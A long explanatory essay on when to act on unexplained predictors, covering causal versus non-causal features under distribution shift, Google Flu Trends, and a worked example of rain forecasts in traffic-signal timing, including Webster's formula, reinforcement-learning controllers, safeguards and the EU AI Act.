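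Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal the problem shown in the table. The model would still predict 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 percent would survive. However, a large calibration error can also mean the model helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes.

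Hospitals therefore need to compare outcomes under the new policy with what would have happened without it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about automated decision systems in general, which they regard as policy changes. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, explains that the comparison should be with the organisation's decision process without the system. A trial that introduces the model for randomly chosen patients or clinics could provide this comparison.

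People can also change the predictor. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out that when algorithms use people's behaviour to make important decisions, people have an incentive to game them. If a bank gave cheaper loans to people who charged their phones every night, more people would do so, including those unlikely to repay. The bird count is safer in this respect, since nobody has an obvious reason to manipulate it and the traffic signals do not affect the nests.

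### Do causal predictors work better in new places?

Even when a decision does not affect the outcome, the predictor may stop working. A common proposal is to use only causes of the outcome as predictors, because a causal mechanism should keep working when other conditions change. In the mathematical version, a model that includes all the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, provided the mechanism stays the same.

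Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they divided a table of data into domains, such as different groups of people, then trained models on some domains and tested them on another. They used existing research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, the four clear causes included education and former smoking. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, because they affect diabetes but a diagnosis can also change them. High blood pressure was mainly an effect.

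In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were more accurate than models trained only on the clear causes of the outcome, both in the training domains and in the new one. The models trained on every feature also lost no more accuracy between domains. Adding effects of the outcome to the clear causes improved accuracy in new domains too. Invariant risk minimization and other methods designed to find stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

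Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, where the records may omit some causes. They do not claim to have refuted the theory. Their strictest selection also discarded a lot of information. For hospital mortality it kept five of 7,491 features, so the comparison partly reflected the effect of having far fewer features. The broader set of arguably causal features is a fairer test, but it did not beat the full set either.

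The theory also concerns the worst case, but many real changes are mild. In the earlier two-input rain forecast, the link with the birds had to fail in about three seasons out of ten before pressure alone gave a lower average error. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did best only under a strong shift.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offer a different explanation for the 16 results. They examined three of the datasets in which causal models had done especially badly. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causal were related to the outcome differently in different domains, while many non-causal features kept the same relation and therefore reliably added information.

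They also simulated data in which the outcome was

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature and r is a list of features labeled non-causal. In training s was 1, and in one of the tests it changed to −1, which reversed the relation between r and the outcome. In a simple version with one feature of each kind and all weights and variances equal to 1, the model with both features has a mean squared error of 1 if nothing changes and 5 after the reversal. The model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases.

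This shows that an unstable feature can do more harm than good, but not that causal features are the stable ones. In the equation, r contributes to y the same way x does, and only the researchers' labels distinguish cause from non-cause. The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Both think the standard assumptions fail in these datasets, and Machlanski and colleagues accept that a non-causal relationship can remain stable across every place a study covers.

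### Hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) suggests why non-causal features might help. Suppose a hidden factor U affects both the recorded features X and the outcome Y, and U's typical value differs between environments. The relation between X and Y can then change between environments even if X causes Y. In one of the paper's simulations, Y rose with X within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that Y fell as X rose.

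A non-causal feature can correct this if it carries information about U. When Reddy and colleagues added such a proxy to simulated data, the error fell. In the rain forecast, the bird count might serve as a proxy for El Niño, the hidden factor. If the same pressure reading is followed by more rain in some El Niño conditions than in others, the count could help the model distinguish those conditions. This would work only while the birds kept responding to El Niño in the same way.

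They also tested five methods on datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used. The table gives average accuracy (in percent) in new domains. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and VREx penalizes differences in error between environments.

| Method | Clear causes | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
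| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

All five methods did worst with only the clear causes, but three did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features. This suggests that most of the improvement from adding features came from restoring plausible causes that the strict selection had removed. The results are consistent with Nastl and Hardt, who compared the best models for each set of features, because the best model here used all the features.

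The evidence for hidden common causes in the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift between places and took their presence as a sign of hidden factors. But other differences, such as states' rules for food assistance, could produce the same measurements. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what the hidden factors might be, but its suggestions are only hypotheses.

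Other studies have found non-causal variables useful. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, a 2025 paper, built one model using only direct causes and another using all the variables. The second did even better on data from outside the training distribution.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, another 2025 paper, reported a different result for predicting whether a language model's answers were correct. Features inside the model that contributed causally to its answers were more reliable predictors under distribution shift than other features. Causes are easier to identify inside a model than in hospital or census records because researchers can change the model's internal features and observe the effect.

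Someone choosing a model's inputs therefore benefits more from knowing whether a feature's relation to the outcome has held across different conditions than from knowing whether the feature causes the outcome.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how a useful predictor can decay. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate current flu levels in the United States from searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, while search data were available almost immediately. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues screened 50 million common searches for those that best matched past CDC figures. On weeks they had held back for testing, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official ones.

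In 2009 the model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual flu season. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues suggested that the model may have been detecting winter as well as flu. Many searches unrelated to flu also rise in winter, so checking 50 million search terms will turn up many that track the season. Google's developers had removed some obvious examples, such as searches about high school basketball, but others may have remained.

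Google revised the model, but the new version was also unreliable. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and at one point were more than double the CDC figure. A forecast based on three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search service, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

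The errors were visible in the official figures within weeks, yet the estimates stayed too high for about two years. Measuring a predictor's errors does little good unless someone has the authority to correct or withdraw it. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining the search data with the delayed CDC figures gave better estimates than either source alone, so the searches still contained useful information.

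### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, compares using an unexplained answer to taking out a loan. The user benefits immediately but may have trouble later, when the answer fails and nobody knows why. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and which, by his account, nobody could explain until 1995. He thinks such loans are often worth taking, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown.

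He argues for finding an explanation mainly because people can use it to tell in advance when a predictor will stop working. If the engineers knew that El Niño linked the birds to the rain, they could watch for changes in how it affected either one. For example, they might stop using the bird count if the birds moved to a region where El Niño had a different effect. Without that theory, they would have to wait for the forecasts to fail.

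Zittrain also worries about unexplained systems that affect one another. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using simple rules to automatically price the same book about flies. One charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 percent of the first's. Together, the rules raised both prices by about 27 percent each full round, and the cheaper copy eventually cost more than $1.7 million.

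The philosopher David Weinberger argues in *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) that some events result from too many small, connected causes for anyone to untangle. A machine-learning model can combine many weak clues into a useful prediction, and it may be hard to understand because the world it describes is complicated. Weinberger supports research into making models more interpretable, but he doesn't accept that a lack of explanation is always a failure.

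Weinberger may be right about some patterns, but success alone does not show that a model has found one of them. Google Flu Trends also worked at first, and later failed. Zittrain acknowledges that some predictable relationships may have no simple theory, but he worries that people will use AI to build new systems that only other AI can predict, and then depend on them.

His comparison with drugs also confuses not knowing how something causes an effect with not knowing whether it does. A clinical trial measures a drug's causal effect directly, even if nobody can explain it. Nobody has done an equivalent experiment on the bird count, so the engineers have neither evidence of a causal effect nor an explanation of the correlation.

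A theory can also give false reassurance. The two explanations for the veery's nesting habits make opposite assumptions about its food supply in La Niña years, yet each sounds plausible by itself. An explanation provides a useful warning only if it makes a testable prediction, such as where the correlation should disappear.

### Conditions for acting

Acting on an unexplained predictor is reasonable if the decision does not change the predictor's link to the outcome, someone monitors that link, and the errors are tolerable. Using the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit fails the first condition, because admission changes the risk of death. The bird count can be used to time traffic signals under that condition, because the signals affect neither the birds nor the rain. A decision that fails the first condition requires an estimate of its causal effect, preferably from a randomized trial.

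Monitoring means comparing forecasts with outcomes soon enough to limit the damage. The city can measure rain, but a seasonal forecast gives it only one new comparison a year. The engineers should therefore keep running the audit's comparison forecast, which leaves out the birds, and decide in advance how much worse the main forecast may get before they switch. They should also watch for changes in how people count the birds, since a new counting method could break the link even if the nesting stayed the same.

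Whether the errors are acceptable depends on how long the link lasts and how quickly someone notices that it has failed. In the two-input example, adding the bird count lowers the squared error by 0.33 per season while the link holds and raises it by 0.78 per season once the link breaks completely. If the cost to the city is proportional to the squared error, each season of undetected failure cancels the gains from 2.3 good seasons. If the engineers would take five seasons to notice a break, the link must last about 12 seasons for the bird count to be worth using.

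This calculation treats one large error the same as several small ones with the same total. That may be acceptable for minor delays, but not if a single bad forecast could lead to blocked ambulances or cars trapped in a flooded underpass. In that case, the city could limit how far the forecast can change a decision, or use the bird count only when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

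## How could such a relationship change the timing of a traffic signal?

Fewer waiting cars can cross a junction per minute of green when it rains, so a city that expects rain may choose longer greens. In the hypothetical city, a high count of nesting birds raises the forecast probability of rain. If the probability passes a threshold, the signals switch to a plan for wet roads. If a high bird count triggered that plan on a dry day, the average driver would wait a second or two longer at a moderately busy junction and considerably longer at a crowded one.

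### Phases, cycles and lost time

A phase is the part of a signal's programme that gives a green light to one set of movements, such as all north–south traffic. The cycle length is the time the signal takes to run through all its phases once. Part of each cycle is lost time, when nobody uses the junction effectively because drivers need a moment to start and the last cars need a moment to clear. Saturation flow is the hourly rate at which queued vehicles would cross the stop line if the light stayed green. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) distinguishes demand, the number of people who want to use a junction in a given period, from volume, the number who get through.

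If each signal cycle loses 10 seconds, a 50-second cycle wastes 20 percent of the time and a 100-second cycle wastes 10 percent. Longer cycles therefore let more cars through per hour, but a driver who just misses the green waits longer for the next one.

Some signals run fixed plans, and others use detectors in the road to extend a green while cars keep arriving. *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a US Federal Highway Administration guide, recommends as a rule of thumb at least four plans for each group of signals, for the morning peak, the average day, the afternoon peak and the evening. Coordinated signals must share a cycle length or run on multiples of it, and the junction that needs the longest cycle usually sets it for the group. A forecast that changes the cycle at one crowded junction could therefore change it along a whole road.

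### What rain does to traffic

According to FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, speeds on main roads with signals fall by 10 to 25 percent on wet pavement. Bad weather can cut saturation flow by 2 to 21 percent and increase start-up delay by 5 to 50 percent. The last two ranges cover all kinds of bad weather, so they don't show the effect of rain alone.

The amount of rain also matters. FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* cites research that found little loss of capacity in light rain, and it puts the loss in heavy rain at 14 to 15 percent. A forecast that gives only the probability of rain doesn't distinguish light rain from heavy rain.

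Lower speeds affect timing in a second way, because engineers try to let a group of cars reach one green after another. For equally spaced signals with balanced traffic in both directions, one of the cycle lengths that achieves this is

cycle = 2 × distance / speed

With signals 450 metres apart and traffic at 50 km/h, the result is 65 seconds. It rises to 72 seconds if speed drops by 10 percent, and to 86 seconds if speed drops by 25 percent.

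### Webster's formula

To find the cycle that minimizes delay at a single junction, engineers often start with a formula by F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds and L is the lost time per cycle. For each phase, engineers divide each lane's traffic by its saturation flow and take the highest ratio, which belongs to the critical lane. Y is the sum of these highest ratios.

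Suppose a junction in the hypothetical city has two phases and loses 5 seconds in each, so L is 10 and the top of the fraction is 20. Each critical lane has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour in dry weather. The engineers assume that rain reduces this by 10 percent, to 1,620.

| Total critical flow (vehicles per hour) | Y, dry | Best cycle, dry | Y, rain | Best cycle, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
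| 1,170 | 0.65 | 57 s | 0.72 | 72 s |
| 1,440 | 0.80 | 100 s | 0.89 | 180 s |

The same 10 percent loss adds 15 seconds to the cycle at the lower flow and 80 seconds at the higher one, because 1 − Y is already small when the junction is busy.

Webster also published a formula for the average delay per vehicle, which Santos, Seco and Neves (2010) describe as semi-empirical:

d = C(1 − λ)² / (2(1 − λx)) + x² / (2q(1 − x)) − 0.65 (C/q²)^(1/3) x^(2 + 5λ)

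Here λ is the share of the cycle that is green for the lane, q is the number of arrivals per second, and x is the lane's traffic as a share of its capacity. The first term is the delay that would occur if cars arrived at even intervals. The second allows for random arrivals. NPTEL's *Traffic Signal Design* explains that a queue can fail to clear in some cycles even when average traffic is below capacity. The third term is a correction.

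If the two critical lanes have equal traffic and equal greens, the average delays are:

| Total critical flow | Cycle | Delay, dry | Delay, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 | 57 s (dry plan) | 20 s | 30 s |
| 1,170 | 72 s (wet plan) | 22 s | 27 s |
| 1,440 | 100 s (dry plan) | 38 s | 216 s |
| 1,440 | 180 s (wet plan) | 48 s | 75 s |

At the lower flow, a wrong forecast adds little delay. Running the wet plan on a dry day adds about one second per driver, and running the dry plan in rain adds about two. Rain itself adds more delay than the wrong plan does.

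At the higher flow, the dry plan seems to work very badly in rain. It gives 90 percent of the cycle to green lights, so the two lanes together can pass 0.9 × 1,620 = 1,458 vehicles an hour. With 1,440 arriving, the junction runs at 99 percent of capacity.

### Limits of the formula near capacity

The 216-second figure is not a realistic forecast for a rainy rush hour. Webster's delay formula gives the average delay once the queue has settled under steady traffic, which takes many hours at 99 percent of capacity. The formula for the best cycle length is also unreliable here. At 1,440 vehicles an hour, it gives 109 seconds if rain cuts saturation flow by 2 percent and 180 seconds if rain cuts it by 10 percent. With a 21 percent cut, the upper end of FHWA's range, traffic exceeds saturation flow and the formula gives a negative number.

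FHWA advises against using the formula where demand approaches capacity. It adds that Webster assumed random arrivals and fixed-time signals, conditions that US junctions rarely meet. *Delay at a Fixed Time Traffic Signal—II* reports that several simplified expressions usually came within 10 percent of Webster's full formula when arrivals were random. This agreement does not remove the problem, because theQ comparisons were between formulas and included no measurements from real junctions.

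The US Highway Capacity Manual, a standard reference, replaces the second and third terms with one that depends on how long the busy period lasts. For random arrivals at a fixed-time signal, the extra delay is

900T × [(x − 1) + √((x − 1)² + 4x / (cT))]

where T is the length of the period in hours and c is the lane's capacity in vehicles per hour. For one hour at 1,440 vehicles, starting without a queue, the average delays are much closer together:

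| Cycle | Delay, dry | Delay, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 41.6 s | 83.3 s |
| 130 s | 44.8 s | 73.3 s |
| 180 s | 53.0 s | 74.6 s |

If the city can choose only between the 100-second and 180-second plans, a false alarm adds 11.4 seconds of delay per driver and missed rain adds 8.7. The longer cycle is worth using only when the probability of rain is above 11.4 / (11.4 + 8.7), or about 57 percent. Suppose local measurements alone give a probability of 52 percent and the bird count raises it to 60. The signals then switch to the longer cycle, and a driver who just misses a green waits 95 seconds for the next one instead of 55.

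But the city could instead use a 130-second cycle, which delays drivers only about three seconds more than the dry plan in dry weather and slightly less than the supposed wet plan in rain. If the engineers used it in every busy hour, they would gain little from any rain forecast, whether or not the forecast relied on the birds.

Rain might not require a longer cycle. FHWA reports that traffic on main roads can fall by 15 to 30 percent, depending on the weather and the time of day. If saturation flow and traffic both fell by 10 percent, Y would stay at 0.80 and the best cycle would stay at 100 seconds. If traffic fell by 15 percent instead, the best cycle would be 82 seconds, which is shorter than on a dry day. The engineers would need to count the cars to know which had happened.

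The bird count also changes only once a year, while rain can start and stop within hours. FHWA recommends that traffic managers use accurate, timely weather information for specific routes. Controllers may need several cycles to synchronize a group of signals after a change of plan, so a few minutes' warning is useful, and a rain gauge or radar can provide it. A seasonal forecast might help the city decide whether to prepare a wet-weather plan, but it is poorly suited to deciding when to run it.

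### Long greens and congestion in past records

In a model trained on the city's own signal records, the link between long cycles and long delays is a more likely source of error than a misleading bird count. Heavy traffic causes long delays, and engineers normally set longer cycles for it, so the two appear together in the records.

The junction in the example shows how large the error could be. The one-hour formula for dry weather gives an average delay of 23 seconds in hours with 1,170 vehicles and a 57-second cycle, and 42 seconds in hours with 1,440 vehicles and a 100-second cycle. Switching the busy hours to the 57-second cycle would raise their delay to 60 seconds, because the shorter cycle wastes more time and leaves the junction at 97 percent of capacity. A model given only cycle lengths and delays would predict that the switch would cut the delay to 23 seconds.

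The model could still forecast delays accurately as long as the engineers kept choosing cycles in the old way. But unlike the commuter's umbrella, signal timing affects the outcome, so the model is a poor guide to choosing the cycle.

Adding traffic counts to the data helps, but it doesn't solve the problem in the busiest hours, which matter most. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an archived guide since replaced by the National Academies' manual, warns that counts at an overloaded junction may miss the true demand. If a lane can pass 800 cars an hour, an observer at the stop line counts 800 whether 820 or 1,000 drivers want to cross. The hour with 1,000 has a longer queue, and an engineer who sees it may extend the green. Long greens would then be associated with worse congestion even among hours with identical counts.

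The engineers could test the timing directly by choosing at random each morning which of two plans to run at the same time of day. If the average delay varies by 8 seconds from day to day, they would need about 40 days with each plan to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-second difference. That is practical, whereas confirming a weak link between birds and seasonal rain could take decades.

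### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A controller could also learn by copying the engineers. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict an expert's recorded actions from what the expert could see, and then acts on its predictions. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a failure of this method that they called causal confusion.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a model that learns to drive from video taken inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light alone, without using the pedestrian in the road. But when the model drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it has no signal to start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

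De Haan and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input. The models still predicted the expert's choices well on held-out recordings, but they performed worse when they had to act. To remedy this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by trying them out or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both methods provide information that the recordings lack.

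In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues reported a related weakness in driving models. They found that models tested on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, planned the car's path mainly from its own speed and similar readings and made little use of the camera images. A model could score well this way because the usual test compared the planned path with the recorded one, and a car's current motion is a good guide to where it will be a few seconds later.

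A signal controller's data would contain an even stronger correlation of this kind. Suppose the city changes plans four times a day and records the current plan every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A model that always repeated the previous plan would be right for 284 of the 288 entries, or 98.6 percent of the time, but if the city let it run the signals, it would never change the plan.

### Reinforcement learning

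Reinforcement learning avoids copying by letting a controller try actions and learn from the results. Every few seconds, the controller receives measurements such as the number of cars in each lane and chooses which phase gets the green. It then receives a reward, a number that might fall as queues grow. One common method, the deep Q-network (DQN), trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

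r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight.

A controller that learns by trial and error can test long greens in light traffic and short greens in heavy traffic. This breaks the link between green length and traffic volume that engineers' habits create in past records. But the controller's early attempts would severely disrupt real traffic, so researchers train these controllers in simulators, where they can come to depend on features that real traffic lacks.

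Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, built a benchmark to measure this problem. It has ten road networks, with between one and 16 signals, based on places in the United States, Germany and China. Controllers trained in one simulator, CityFlow, and then ran in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. The researchers first matched the two simulators so that average travel times differed by at most about 19 seconds. They then changed one thing at a time in SUMO, using 33 settings in all:

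- What the controller sees. Detectors gave noisy readings, failed completely or covered only a short stretch of road.
- What its actions do. Requested greens arrived 20 to 60 seconds late, or the rules of US signal programmes blocked some changes of phase.
- How vehicles move. Drivers followed, braked and accelerated as they might with different loads, in rain or in snow.
- What counts as success. The city also cared about emissions, safety or fairness, which the training reward had left out.

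The benchmark used two base controllers, a DQN and PressLight, which is designed to balance the queues before and after each junction. It tested them unchanged and with 18 methods meant to help them transfer.

The unchanged controllers performed worse under every kind of change. Late green lights lowered performance the most, but the methods for handling them also recovered the most. The two best methods predicted what traffic would look like when the light turned green. Another method trained with the delay but acted on current traffic, and it recovered much less. Restrictions on changing phase lowered performance only slightly, and the methods for handling them also worked reliably.

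For the other changes, no method worked on every network and setting. Detector failures did comparatively little damage, but in the DQN results even the best method tended to make performance worse. The busiest networks generally lost the most performance and recovered the most. On the least congested network, a single junction in Ingolstadt, the best method did not improve on leaving the controller alone. With the best method for each case, the two base controllers' results, measured by travel time, were within a factor of two of each other in 76 percent of cases.

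Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the best methods tend to estimate what has changed, such as the true number of cars behind a noisy reading, instead of training a controller to ignore the change. But in their results, when vehicles moved differently, estimating the new driving behaviour worked about as well as training across a wide range of behaviours. When the measure of success changed, only the method that estimated the new goals improved on the unchanged controller. However, the researchers had designed that method to keep the unchanged controller as an option, so it could never do worse.

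The rain setting is also more severe than its name suggests. It increases the time gap between cars from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, the minimum distance from 0.5 to 2.5 metres, and vehicle length slightly. By a rough calculation, these changes reduce saturation flow by about a third, well beyond FHWA's range of 2 to 21 percent. The setting for lightly loaded vehicles uses the same gaps and vehicle length, which means that much of the measured effect is unrelated to rain.

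All the runs used the same random seed, and the choice of seed alone can change what a network learns. The "real" traffic was also simulated, so the benchmark is better evidence that transfer can fail than of how often it would fail on actual streets.

### What deployed systems use

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction, then suggests changes to the existing signal plan. These might include a few more seconds of green at certain hours or a different offset between neighbouring signals. The city's engineers decide whether to make the change. Google has reported early results of up to 30 percent fewer stops and up to 10 percent lower emissions at junctions, though these are its own figures for the best cases.

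Surtrac, a signal-control system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, sets signal timings automatically within limits that engineers choose. Cameras or other detectors measure approaching traffic, and a computer at each junction repeatedly schedules the green lights to minimize expected waiting time. It sends the expected departures to the next junction, where they are included in that junction's schedule. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the developers drove test routes with the existing timing plans and then with Surtrac. They reported that travel times fell by about 25 percent and waiting times by about 40 percent.

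Before-and-after comparisons like these can mislead. Traffic may change between the two periods for other reasons, and a junction that a city picks for its poor performance may improve anyway. The gain also depends on how old the previous plan was. FHWA recommends reviewing signal timing every three to five years, so if the old plan was overdue for review, a new system may get credit for improvements that an ordinary retiming would have brought.

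The published descriptions of both systems are about traffic, and neither presents a rain forecast as a main input. If rain slows the cars, Surtrac's detectors will register longer queues within a cycle or two. A rain forecast is therefore much less useful to a controller that measures queues directly, and a bird count is even less useful.

FHWA describes agencies that already lengthen the signal cycle and allow for slower travel between signals during snowstorms. They adjust existing plans because snowstorms are too rare for them to collect much traffic data. An automated system would therefore also have few examples of storms to learn from.

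### Minimum greens, fallback plans and field trials

A bad forecast can waste drivers' time, but safeguards limit the danger. The controller allows time for yellow and red clearance between phases, and a separate device, the signal monitor, detects conflicting greens. As long as the city keeps the rain forecast from affecting either one, a wrong bird count can't give two crossing roads a green at the same time.

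Engineers also set a minimum green so that drivers have time to react and, where necessary, pedestrians have time to cross. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on major roads with speed limits above 40 mph, and 2 to 5 seconds for left turns. The time pedestrians need can also determine the minimum length of the whole cycle. In an FHWA example, a crossing needs 20 seconds and its phase gets 25 percent of the cycle, so the cycle must last at least 80 seconds. At a junction with that requirement, the 57-second and 72-second plans would both be lengthened to 80 seconds, so the rain forecast would not change the timing.

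A maximum green limits errors in the other direction. It keeps other drivers from waiting indefinitely, even if a broken detector reports a constant stream of cars. In the two-phase example, a maximum of 60 seconds per phase would limit the cycle to 130 seconds, so the controller could not run the 180-second plan, whatever the forecast. Some methods in *Sim2Signal* use a similar safeguard called action shielding. If the controller selects a change that the rules forbid, the shield substitutes the controller's highest-ranked permitted choice.

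The city also needs a plan for missing or implausible inputs. The simplest is to return to the ordinary signal timing for that time of day, which requires no forecast or detectors. Missing data are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported nothing and the rest missed 29 percent of their measurements on average. A controller should therefore be able to distinguish an empty lane from a detector that isn't reporting.

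A fallback that starts only when data is missing would not catch a bird count that arrives on time and falls within its usual range but no longer correlates with rain. To detect that, the engineers would need the audit's comparison forecast, which leaves out the birds. They could also have the controller record the plan it ran, the forecast and whether it rained, so that someone can later check whether the forecast improved the choice of plan.

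Before adopting a wet-weather plan, the city could try it on randomly chosen rainy days, as in the test of long and short cycles. If it rains at the relevant hour on 100 days a year, testing each plan on 40 rainy days would take about ten months. The trial would show whether the plan reduces delay in rain, but not whether the bird count improves the forecast. The engineers would have to check that separately, because a wrong forecast could put the plan into use on a dry day, when it is a bad choice.

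### Does the EU AI Act cover signal timing?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, may cover some signal-timing systems, though it does not name them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of road traffic. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. An explanatory recital narrows this for critical infrastructure to systems that directly protect people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

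A system that only chooses among approved plans to reduce delay is probably not a safety component, at least if separate equipment enforces the clearance times and minimum greens. Its failure would normally cause queues. A system that sets how long pedestrians have to cross, or determines when a junction is clear enough for the next green, is much more likely to count as one. Cases in between are harder to judge. For example, a failure that lets a queue back up onto a motorway or block an ambulance could endanger people even though the system is meant to save time.

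The high-risk duties were due to apply to this category from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

If the Act classified the hypothetical city's system as high-risk, its provider would have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider would also need a written agreement with any company that supplied a component, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A forecasting company that kept its inputs secret might then have to tell the provider about the bird count, though the Act does not prohibit an input merely because nobody can explain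 it.
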